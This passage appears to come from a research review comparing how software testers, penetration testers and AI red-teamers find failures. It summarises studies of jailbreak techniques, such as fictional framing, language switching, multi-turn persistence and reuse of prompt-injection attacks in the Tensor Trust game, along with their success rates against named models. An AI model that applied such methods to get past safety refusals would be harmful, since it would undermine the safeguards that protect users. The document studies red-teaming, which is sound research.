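Comparing the chatbot's answers with each other is harder than comparing the calculator's. If the calculator gave a different result from yesterday's, something had probably changed. The chatbot words its reply differently every time, so the tester has to decide which differences matter. For example, one reply might give the correct refund amount but leave out the deadline for claiming it, and a passenger who missed the deadline could lose the whole refund.

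She then tells the chatbot that the railway cancelled her train. It apologises, explains the £10 fee, and offers her £50 for a £60 ticket. The subtraction is right and the answer agrees with the rule she has been using, but the fee applies only when the passenger cancels, so she should get the full £60. A former ticket clerk would see the mistake at once, but the tester might ask the question 20 more times, get £50 every time, and conclude that the chatbot was reliable.

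A passenger could also ask whether it is worth complaining about a missed funeral. There may be no rule to look up, and two experienced clerks might disagree about what a good answer would be. More knowledge helps the tester see what is at stake, but the tester still has to use judgement to assess the answer.

### From text editors to language models

None of these studies tested an AI system. Of the three kinds of knowledge, domain knowledge seems the most likely to carry over to AI testing, since a passenger is owed the same refund whether a calculator or a chatbot works it out. Such failures were also often simple to provoke, which suggests that a ticket clerk with no skill at attacking models could expose serious errors by asking ordinary questions.

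Knowledge of the system may be less useful to red-teamers than to software testers, or at least go out of date sooner. The programs in the filmed sessions had been in development for more than ten years, and their testers understood how the features affected one another. Red-teamers often can't tell why a model failed, and a developer may replace the model before red-teamers have learned how it tends to behave. A failure they remember from the old model can still suggest what to try next, but the new model may not fail in the same way.

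Generic knowledge could also lose some of its value. Almost anyone notices a crash or a diagram that runs off the page, but a fluent wrong answer looks much like a correct one. Windfalls do happen with AI systems, though. The red-teamers who noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice seem to have had one.

The drawbacks of exploration would also change. A chat transcript automatically records the tester's exact inputs, which removes much of the logging that the students disliked. But the same inputs may not reproduce the failure, and it is no easier to trace what the tester has covered.

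The comparison with scripts is the hardest result to apply to AI red-teaming. A script for a chatbot would be a fixed list of prompts, which a computer can run thousands of times at little cost, leaving people to judge the replies. The hours that students spent running tests on a text editor don't show how much time people would need for that. A fair experiment would give all red-teamers the same total time. One group would write all its prompts in advance, another would respond to what it saw, and a third would work from an expert's list. The experimenters would also need to plant failures in the chatbot, or an error like the £50 refund might never appear in the results.

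## How penetration testers look for weaknesses

Penetration testers look for faults that would let an attacker in, usually in systems that somebody else built and that they have only a few days to learn. This makes their work closer to red-teaming than that of most of the software testers described so far, who were looking for faults that would hinder users. However, the research on how penetration testers search covers ordinary networks and programs, not AI models.

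Much of this research relies on testers' own accounts. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security professionals for about an hour each. All were men from in or around Central Europe with at least four years in the field. The researchers approached security contest finalists, conference participants and others, and asked each interviewee to recommend more people, so the sample probably leans towards the successful and well connected. For *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) used three written reports by professional teams that had tried to break a media player's copy protection, forge a licence key, and log in to a password system without valid credentials. Seven researchers made 459 notes on the reports, then agreed on a model of how the teams had worked.

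### From a scan to a hypothesis

Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, observed that experts and beginners follow the same procedure. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, describe a version they adapted from Votipka's earlier research. The tester gathers information about the target, works out how it functions, and looks for places where an outsider can give it input. The tester then tries many inputs, checks whether any odd results are vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit), and reports those that are.

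The first step is reconnaissance, which for a network is mostly scanning. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recorded the screens of ten professionals as they attacked a university's network. One of them started two scans, which listed the machines and the services running on them. The tester noticed in the results a mail server that might forward email for anyone without a login, and tested it. About 24 minutes after starting the first scan, the tester noted that the server didn't seem to have rejected the attempt. A further test confirmed the weakness. Someone red-teaming a chatbot usually has no such list and has to learn what the system does by talking to it.

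After reconnaissance, testers rely on an idea of how the system should behave. Happe and Cito found that testers build this mental model from experience and revise it as they work, looking for operations that might produce something unexpected. For example, on a website with several kinds of user, a tester logs in as one user and requests another user's data, expecting a refusal. If the site returns a page instead, it may be a serious leak, or it may show only data that the logged-in user is allowed to see. Testers without a description of the access rules must infer them from the site's responses, and interviewees said that these access checks took most of the time and effort in website testing.

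If a penetration tester sends a malformed request and the site returns an error, the cause could be a vulnerability, a filter that worked, or a harmless bug. The tester's next move depends on the cause. A red-teamer has a similar problem with refusals, which could come from the model itself or from a separate filter in front of it.

The teams in Ceccato and colleagues' study treated failures as clues. When one team couldn't attach a debugger (a tool for watching a program run), it guessed that the program was already attached to a debugger of its own, which would block any other. Teams could test such guesses by running further analyses or by writing a small program with the same suspected protection, which is easier to study than the original. The teams wrote their reports afterwards, so the reports are probably tidier than the work was, and none of the reports recorded how long each activity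 took.

### Intuition and its blind spots

Interviewees often told Happe and Cito that they relied on intuition. One said, "I believe there is some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When the researchers asked further, this intuition turned out to be largely remembered patterns. A former programmer looked for the mistakes he used to make. Others became interested whenever they saw a programming language they distrusted or a feature that developers often get wrong, such as file uploads. Some recognised systems from hacking contests, and some looked for a weakness because they had recently read about it.

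Happe and Cito warn that this kind of experience can mislead. A tester who always checks file uploads will find weaknesses there, which seems to confirm that file uploads are the right place to look. The same tester may never learn about weaknesses in areas they ignore. Memory is therefore a poor guide to where the weaknesses are, even for a tester who has found hundreds.

The interviewees' partial remedy was to combine intuition with checklists. All who tested websites used both, in no fixed order. They also ran automated scans to catch the obvious problems and asked colleagues, whom Happe and Cito compare to a "human checklist". One tester admitted that motivation drops after three or four days on the same website, which is another reason not to rely on intuition alone.

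### Choosing a target and giving up

One or two people typically spend five to ten days on a penetration test, so they have to choose carefully where to look. Happe and Cito's interviewees distinguished between searching for known weaknesses, such as outdated software, and hunting for new ones. The type of assignment largely determines which a tester does. Testers don't spend days looking for an unknown flaw in a standard product if the customer's own settings are likely to be easier to attack.

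They also skip work that wouldn't tell the customer much. When testing a company's internal network, they often start with access to one of its computers, because they assume a real attacker would eventually trick an employee into providing it.

The teams attacking protected programs kept asking whether an approach was worth the effort. One of the programs had about 338,000 lines of code, far too many to read, so the teams first narrowed the search, for instance by finding which parts handled input and output. They then took what Ceccato and colleagues call the path of least resistance. A team could wait for a program to decrypt its own code and copy the result, instead of breaking the encryption. They built elaborate workarounds only when easier methods had failed, and sometimes they gave up.

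Nosco and colleagues express the same trade-off as a formula:

profit = (likelihood × value) − (time × skill)

Suppose a team thinks it has a 50% chance of finding a weakness worth 40 points, and expects a hacker of skill level 2 to need five days. The profit is (0.5 × 40) − (2 × 5) = 10, so the target looks worthwhile. After a day, the team discovers that the job will take a level 3 hacker eight more days. The profit is now (0.5 × 40) − (3 × 8) = −4, so the team should move on. These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to guess its own, but the formula shows why giving up can be sensible.

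Nosco and colleagues argue that hackers tend to give up too late. Hackers typically choose one piece of software and study it in depth before they see any sign that it contains a useful flaw. The researchers propose a breadth-first strategy in which beginners prepare as many programs as possible for a fuzzer, a tool that automatically feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs. When beginners get stuck, they write down what they have learned and start on another program, leaving the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues.

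Nosco and colleagues tried breadth-first and depth-first strategies with two teams over two successive weeks and reported substantial evidence that breadth-first was better. But a short experiment favours a strategy that produces results quickly, and fuzzers can keep running after a person has moved on. Persistence can also succeed. The paper mentions researchers at Google who found 26 bugs in the Safari browser after a year of work with custom-built tools.

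In the university trial, some testers moved on too soon. The one who found the open mail server had also noticed a directory server and called it "less interesting but still worth investigating later", but never went back. Other participants reported that server as vulnerable. Six of the ten broke into a management system for the university's servers through its web page, but no one broke into an older machine with the same weakness. Its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to load the page, and they gave up. (The trial's AI agents got in from the command line.)

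### Ten professionals on one network

Lin and colleagues' trial gives the most detailed comparison of individual testers on a real system. The researchers recruited through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, then chose ten people partly for their qualifications. Each received $2,000 and an ordinary student's account on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The testers had access for four days and were asked to work for at least 10 hours. The researchers told them to test as they would for a client and suggested that they put the most serious weaknesses first.

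The ten testers made 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The valid reports covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities. The rate of false reports was much lower than in the experiments with a text editor, where most of the testers were students.

| Tester | Valid findings | Critical findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total score | Self-rated hacking skill (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
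| P1 | 13 | 1 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 8 |
| P2 | 8 | 4 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 8 |
| P4 | 13 | 6 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 8 |
| P5 | 7 | 4 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 | 6 |
| P3 | 7 | 3 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 6 |
| P8 | 4 | 3 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 | 7 |
| P9 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 8 |
| P10 | 6 | 1 | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 7 |
| P6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 | 6 |
| P7 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 6 |

Every participant found at least one critical vulnerability, which gave them administrator privileges or control of a machine. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were found by only one or two people each, so any tester working alone would have missed most of what the group found.

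The testers each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, but luck probably explains part of that range. Nobody could examine 8,000 machines in 10 hours, so the results depended on where people happened to look. If all ten testers had been equally good and their finds had been independent, their counts would typically have differed from the average by about 2.6. They actually differed by about 3.6, which suggests that some testers were better than others, though not enormously so.

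Lin and colleagues also found no correlation between active time and success, but this is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. They measured active time by typing, which misses time spent reading, thinking or waiting for a scan. P1, who ranked first, had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the computer that recorded the session. And with only ten people, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant.

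The conditions were also easier than in a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved actions they would normally have blocked. As in most real exercises, the group's coverage is unknown.

### What the score rewards

To rank the testers, Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding and added up the results:

total score = sum of (complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight is 8 for a critical finding, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. The weights rise steeply because companies that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities pay disproportionately more for serious ones. Complexity depends on two ratings from 1 to 10, *D* for how hard the weakness is to detect and *E* for how hard it is to exploit:

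- If the tester exploited the weakness, complexity = *D* + *E*.
- If the tester only confirmed that it was there, complexity = *D* − 0.2 × *E*.

A weakness has a *D* of 2 if a scanner can detect it, 4 if finding it requires public hacking tools or a fair amount of manual work, and 10 if finding it requires the resources of a nation state.

The formula can give very different findings the same score. One critical weakness let anyone take over a Windows computer without logging in. It was trivial to find and exploit (*D* = 1, *E* = 1), so it scored 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 points. A low-severity website flaw with *D* = 4 and *E* = 4 also scores 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, although a university would surely rather hear about the Windows weakness.

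Exploiting a weakness makes an even bigger difference. With *D* = 2 and *E* = 8, complexity is 10 if the tester exploits the weakness and 0.4 if they only confirm it. P4 found as many vulnerabilities as P1 and far more critical ones, but came third among the humans. P4's complexity score implies that the organisers counted only two or three of the 13 findings as exploited. If P4 had exploited all 13, P4's total would have been 153, compared with P1's 111.4.

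The ranking may also contain an error. In the trial's full list of findings, P4's severity weights add up to 72, not 64, which would put P4 ahead of P2.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from normal practice, which favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit, because they wanted to measure technical skill. That aim is reasonable for comparing abilities. But the written instructions told participants to give a client the best value, so some may have lost points by following them. Someone who confirms a dangerous weakness and moves on may serve a client better than someone who spends two hours proving that it can be exploited.

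The researchers write that the top performers, P1 and P2, combined automated scans with thorough manual analysis, while weaker testers relied too much on their tools and didn't check the results. This fits what Happe and Cito's interviewees said, but the ranking partly reflects the scoring formula, which gives a low *D* to anything a scanner can detect. Ten of P4's 13 findings had a *D* of 2, and P4 found the most critical vulnerabilities.

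Even professionals had difficulty judging how serious a finding was. P3 discovered that anyone could read a directory of 27,000 users without logging in, but reported it as informational. The organisers rated it critical. P1 rated an exposed database program critical, while the organisers rated it low. Neither error affected the score, but a client who trusted P3's rating might have left the directory open.

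### Experience, certificates and habits of mind

Employers commonly use certificates to choose penetration testers, but the trial offers little support for this. The participants who listed the OSCP, a well-known penetration testing certificate, included the two lowest scorers as well as the people who came fourth and fifth. Lin and colleagues defend certificates by citing surveys in which employers prefer certified staff and pay them more, but these surveys don't show that certified testers find more weaknesses.

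A record of past discoveries looks somewhat more promising. The four participants who had found critical vulnerabilities in programs with at least 500,000 users averaged 78 points, compared with 50 for the other six. But one of the four, P9, who runs a penetration-testing firm, came seventh. Confidentiality agreements also keep some testers from describing their best work, according to P10's entry.

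The testers' ratings of their own skill predicted their total scores surprisingly well. The top three all rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10, although so did P9. Across the ten testers, total score had a correlation of about 0.6 with that rating and about 0.7 with self-rated skill at attacking websites. But participants gave five such ratings, and with so few people the highest of five correlations could be this high by chance. These results justify a larger trial, but they are too weak a basis for hiring testers by self-rating.

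To study a related task, reading code for security flaws, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report anything suspicious. The developers were reading code rather than attacking a running system as penetration testers do, but the study had an advantage over the university trial because the researchers knew what there was to find.

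Testers may also differ in how they think. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 security professionals who had attacked a simulated company network, with two eight-hour days to do so. Beforehand, they had filled in questionnaires on their appetite for risk and on how much the wording of a choice affected their decisions, and had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A language model sorted the security alerts they triggered into 11 kinds of technique.

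The psychological scores predicted which techniques people used. Those who did better on the puzzles did less reconnaissance and more lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to another). Whether someone had competed in the expert or the open division made no significant difference (*p* = 0.584). Kim and colleagues suggest that, among skilled attackers, habits of thought may shape tactics more than training or experience does.

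Their analysis doesn't test the two explanations equally well. The statistical model let each psychological score have a different effect on each technique, but gave expertise only one overall effect. It could therefore detect whether experts triggered more alerts in total, but not whether they preferred different techniques. An expert who did less scanning and more lateral movement might have looked like a non-expert.

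The evidence for the psychological scores is also weaker than it seems. The numbers of alerts varied much more than the model assumed, which normally makes chance patterns look significant, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more cautious. After a rough correction, which divides each test result by the excess variation, the puzzle scores and one of the two scales on wording remain significant, but the other scale and appetite for risk do not. The researchers also had to leave out 31 participants, largely because their data were incomplete.

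Kim and colleagues measured what people tried, not whether it worked. More lateral movement could mean that an attack was succeeding or that somebody was wandering around the network. Their results don't show that reflective people make better attackers, or that expertise is useless.

Both the trial and the psychological study included only people who already worked in security, and differences in experience may matter less within such a group than between professionals and beginners. Years of work may also be a poor measure of experience. In Votipka's research, experts stood out for the variety of security experience they could draw on. By that measure, someone who has tested the same kind of website for ten years could be less experienced than someone who has spent three years attacking websites, phones and company networks.

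## How people who are good at attacking language models work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people about how and why they attack language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks online, then asked them for more names. The group included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm.

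The study uses grounded theory, meaning the researchers built their theory from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. They labelled more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels until new interviews added little.

### Play, guesswork and shared finds

Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described sitting down with a passing question and getting "trapped for an hour or two". Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many enjoyed the attention a good example brought them online.

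Inie and colleagues call the participants' attitude an "alchemist mindset". One participant described "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks", and thought this was healthy because it kept people from trusting their own theories about the models too much. Others relied on intuition, much as penetration testers do. A few were more methodical. One made a grid of attack methods against characteristics such as age, race and gender, to see where the model failed most.

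Good ideas spread quickly through Twitter, Reddit and private group chats, and even professional red-teamers took ideas from Twitter. Most participants had no system for recording their prompts and results, though many thought they should. Their attacks also went out of date, sometimes within weeks, as developers changed the models.

The researchers sorted what participants did into 35 techniques and 12 strategies, which form five families:

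- Language: the attacker changes the form of the text, for instance by using code or a more formal style.
- Rhetoric: the attacker uses tactics that also work on people, such as persuasion, distraction or asking for a little more each time.
- Possible worlds: the attacker describes a setting in which different physical or moral rules apply.
- Fictionalising: the attacker borrows a familiar genre or role without inventing a whole world.
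- Stratagems: the attacker exploits how the system works, for instance by asking again in the hope of a different answer, or gets the model to help with the attack.

A red-teamer who has been relying on stories could use this list to find another approach. The study didn't measure how often each approach worked, so the list can't be used to decide which to try first. Many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the paper was finalized.

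### Red-teaming as a search

The 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed sound much less like alchemists. Twelve had created their own collections of red-team prompts, and ten had reused other people's. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had computer science backgrounds.

Twenty of the 22 practitioners thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. They wanted a high attack success rate, but also successes that differed from one another. One participant complained that a popular collection listed more than 100 harmful actions, most of them rewordings of the same few. The other two saw red-teaming as recognising bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself.

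Only three of the 22 participants studied conversations longer than a single message, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. These choices may reflect what their field rewards more than what finds failures. One participant disliked rewriting prompts, which is most of what a human red-teamer does, because he thought it contributed little to the technology.

### A winning report at DEF CON

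The 2024 DEF CON contest required entrants to prove that OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaved worse than its documentation claimed. Few of the hobbyists had bothered with that kind of proof. In an account published by CSET, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes how they did it.

The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak. Asking for dangerous information outright failed, and so did giving a well-meaning reason, but switching between languages and formats worked. After the judges suggested improvements, the winner added statistics and earned a first bounty.

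On the second day, the organisers added a harder category that called for hundreds of samples. The winner didn't understand what counted as a "flaw" and asked an organiser. The answer led to the winning report, which attacked the model card instead of the model. The card didn't cover whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' own account, describes the card as so broad that one could read it as promising such advice.

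At first the winner tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions. This worked well, but someone had to read every answer closely to check that it was wrong. The winner then asked about laws that didn't exist. Any summary of an imaginary law has to be false, so the question provided a partial oracle, like the negative refund from the railway's calculator. The judges thought eight such prompts were not quite enough and asked for 20. The winner wrote 12 more, and the organisers changed the model card.

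The winner credits understanding what a flaw was, having a sense of where a false answer could hurt somebody, and knowing one fact about how language models behave, which is that they readily make things up.

### Why success stories aren't enough

Interviews with people who are good at jailbreaking models can't show whether unsuccessful people have the same habits, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 people try to jailbreak a model and 50 become known for it. A researcher interviews those 50 and finds that 45 of them kept going after a refusal. If 855 of the other 950 also kept going, the rate is 90% in both groups, and the researcher would be wrong to conclude that persistence explains why the 50 succeeded.

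Both interview studies selected people for being visible, which isn't quite the same as being good. Inie and colleagues started with the most active posters, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ranked candidates by downloads, citations and stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One person told Inie and colleagues that they couldn't think of a model they had failed to break, but people who usually failed would probably have quit before the researchers could interview them. Inie and colleagues say that their method is for discovering ideas, not verifying hypotheses.

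The winner's three reasons are no more reliable as an explanation, because some of the others among the contest's 495 participants may have understood all three points but picked a less fruitful topic.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, come closer to a fair comparison because they also recorded failures. They asked 92 people to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help write a fake news story. Everyone had unlimited attempts and could stop at any time. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers called them novices.

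The self-rated experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices never got past a refusal. But 41 of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, so they may have done better because they remembered more attacks, not because they had a better method. The novices' ideas were more varied. Some novices came up with a new kind of pretext, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once.

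### Five skills and the evidence for them

These accounts suggest five skills that might distinguish good red-teamers: guessing why a model refused, changing one thing at a time, persisting over several turns, applying an idea to a new target, and proving that a failure is systematic. None of the studies measured these skills in individuals and checked whether the more skilled people found more failures, so the evidence for each skill is indirect. It is also much weaker for some skills than for others.

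A good guess about why a model refused should save many useless attempts. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study tested such guesses by writing a model's hidden instructions himself, so he could see whether an attack had overridden them. The teams attacking protected software similarly built small programs to study a suspected defence.

The guess is harder on a real product. At DEF CON, a separate filter model checked for harmful requests, but when it found one it only instructed OLMo to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, and even McGregor and colleagues didn't discover that it was more permissive than they had expected until they were processing reports.

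The only evidence that such guesses help human red-teamers is self-report. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated attackers under the same limits, counting a success only if three model graders agreed. The two that wrote each message based on the conversation so far succeeded on 67% and 60% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. The three that planned their messages beforehand succeeded on between 18% and 45%. Using the replies may explain the gap, but the attackers also differed in other ways, and a program can react usefully to a refusal without identifying its cause.

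The usual way to find out which part of an attack matters is to change one thing at a time. Yu and colleagues did this with the most effective jailbreak in their collection. Renaming its characters made little difference, but removing either of two other parts cut its success rate almost in half.

However, they had started with an attack that worked. In their experiment with 92 people, 39 of the 46 novices began by asking for the fake story outright, and 21 then made small changes to the request. All these attempts failed. Careful small changes therefore seem more useful for understanding an attack than for finding one, though there are no data on whether people who work this way find more failures.

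Persistence can mean continuing the same conversation or starting again. The best-known result on long conversations comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. People who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept automated single-message attacks to single-digit success rates. Because the long attacks came from people and the short ones from programs, the result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to conversation length. A fair test would give the same people one message in some attempts and ten in others.

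Trying again helps some automated attackers a lot. When Zhang and colleagues cut the limit from 50 exchanges to 10 and restricted retries, one attacker's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 57% to 32%, but another's hardly changed (24% and 25%). Retries also bring diminishing returns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker that keeps refining its prompts achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step. Some drop after that is inevitable, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones for later. Still, the attacker would have lost almost half of its successes if it had stopped after one step.

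There is better evidence that people benefit from reusing an idea on a new target. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a few people wrote attacks that worked in many scenarios. More evidence comes from the records of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model guarding a pretend bank account and try to break into other players' accounts. Each player can read every attack on their own account.

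In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from the game. Within a week, players had used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time and had never reached them. Players reused attacks that seemed to have nearly worked about as rarely as those that plainly failed. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed (attacks that make the model grant access directly), the attacker had received the text before first using it.

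So borrowing produced many real successes, but that doesn't show that the borrowers were more skilled. Most were already attacking a lot, and they had the winning text in front of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the guard in 78% of attacks on other players, so a "new target" was usually the same model with different instructions. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques go out of date sooner than broader strategies. This suggests that the harder skill is seeing which part of an attack will still work on another model, and counting copied texts can't measure that skill.

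Showing that a failure is systematic takes some statistics. Suppose a model card claims that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions. A single failure doesn't contradict this, because the claim allows for one in 20. But if a red-teamer asks 100 questions and the model fails on ten, the claim is doubtful, because a model that refused 95% would fail at least ten times in only about 3% of such tests.

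A test of a model's claimed failure rate works only if the red-teamer chose the questions before seeing the answers. If a model fails 5% of the time, as claimed, someone who asks 1,000 questions can expect about 50 failures. By reporting only those 50 and 50 refusals, they could make the model appear to fail half the time. The DEF CON organisers logged every prompt and reply, which made this kind of selection easier to catch.

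Many participants found this way of thinking unfamiliar. They submitted 200 reports, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure. One security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges wanted more. After several discussions with them, he learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he won two $500 bounties and another $1,000 for the best body of work.

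These are real outcomes, but the organisers had decided to pay most for systematic failures, so people who could prove them were bound to do well. The rejections also don't show that the other hackers lacked ability, because the organisers deliberately gave them little direction and changed the criteria during the event.

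## What subject experts and affected people notice

Someone who gets past a refusal usually knows it, because the model has done what it was supposed to refuse. Other failures are harder to notice because they look like helpful answers. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, gives an example from a 2024 exercise. A red-teamer asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give them relevant names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif.

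The red-teamer saw that the three men in the story had Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and that each had the vice a local stereotype attaches to his group. Eliciting the story took no skill, but a foreign reader without local knowledge might see only a short, rather moral story. Proving that the model had followed the stereotypes would take more than this one story, since a model that assigned the three names at random would produce the same pairing one time in six.

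*Reality Check* (2025), a paper arguing for new ways to evaluate AI's real-world effects, counts people as expert red-teamers if they know about either adversarial attacks or the subject matter. Does knowing the subject help a person provoke failures, recognise them, or both?

### Separating attackers from judges

Ganguli and colleagues couldn't match their crowd's attacks to the workers' backgrounds. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), made background part of the experiment. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break a rule, and 286 people, many of them from the first group, judged the results. The chatbot is long out of date, but few other studies compare insiders with outsiders at both attacking and judging.

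A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five settings:

- the rule to make the chatbot break
- how hard to push: low, medium or high
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

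One red-teamer might have to push gently for stereotypes about Asian women while asking for film recommendations, and another to push hard for dangerous advice. The aim was to keep people from all trying the same familiar attacks.

To see whether this worked, the researchers sorted samples of conversations into 20 themes. The samples included conversations from Anthropic's crowd exercise, the 2023 DEF CON contest, and real use where users had flagged a model's bad behavior. The most common themes in the new exercise were gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, which matched the aim of the instructions.

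Weidinger and colleagues say that their instructions improved coverage, but their counts don't show a wider search. The three largest themes made up 56% of their conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The instructions were still useful because they let the organisers control where people looked. For example, the organisers collected enough conversations about each combination of race and gender to find that the chatbot was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men.

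The red-teamers in all three exercises largely missed what bothered ordinary users. Advice and recommendations were the subject of 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but no more than 1.3% of the conversations in any of the exercises. Users may flag an answer for being useless rather than harmful, but the gap is still very large.

Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on it, and outsiders made the other half. The judges normally belonged to the group too, but the researchers had outsiders judge some conversations for comparison.

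| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Belonging to the group clearly affected how people judged hate speech, but had no statistically significant effect on their attacks. According to the paper's text, members flagged 45% of conversations under the two rules together and outsiders flagged 30%. The paper's tables put the outsiders' figure at 38% or 39%, which fits the separate figures for each rule much better.

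The two kinds of judge also seemed to notice different things. Members more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when it didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to accept a disclaimer as enough. These patterns come from the researchers' reading of a sample of the judges' explanations, so they are less certain than the percentages.

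The study had no correct answers to check verdicts against, so a judge who flagged more conversations wasn't necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that group members' judgments should take priority because members have lived with such remarks and would suffer the harm. That is a good reason to give them authority, but it isn't evidence that their extra flags were right. Only 17% of the conversations in this comparison had judges of both kinds, so the researchers were mostly comparing verdicts on different conversations.

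The study also had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge conversations about their subjects. It had no comparison group of laypeople for these conversations, so it doesn't show what professional knowledge added.

### Settling disagreements

Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained why. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

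In one case, a user complained about racism from a white woman, and the chatbot replied that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed with parts of both judges' explanations but decided the chatbot hadn't broken the rule, because it acknowledged the user's experience and rejected a generalisation the user had introduced.

Some disagreements were about the rule itself. Judges couldn't agree, for instance, on whether a story that describes violence against slaves "promotes" violence. An organiser who only averaged the ratings wouldn't learn that the rule needed rewriting. But the researchers assessed arbitration only by reading the explanations, which they found thoughtful, and didn't test whether it produced better verdicts.

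Judging was also expensive. Participants spent 1,622 hours on it, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent attacking.

### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had the same people attack and judge. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where people often assume that anyone who didn't study in Seoul is less capable. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice.

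Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. The success rate isn't comparable with rates from other exercises, because participants judged their own attempts.

Many participants drew on their own lives. A private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the model for a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about him. The model added, without being asked, that the fictional tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants also objected when a model treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by personal effort, which an outsider might well have taken for sensible careers advice.

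Participants also said that experience told them what to ask next. When a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, they pressed harder on that point. One said that without the experience "you can't ask deeper questions". That is plausible, but no outsiders tried the task for comparison. The most common approach, used in 37 of the 82 attempts, was to have the model play a prejudiced character, which takes little inside knowledge.

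The researchers found that participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But a more sensitive participant would also be more likely to call a reply biased, and so would record more successes from the same replies.

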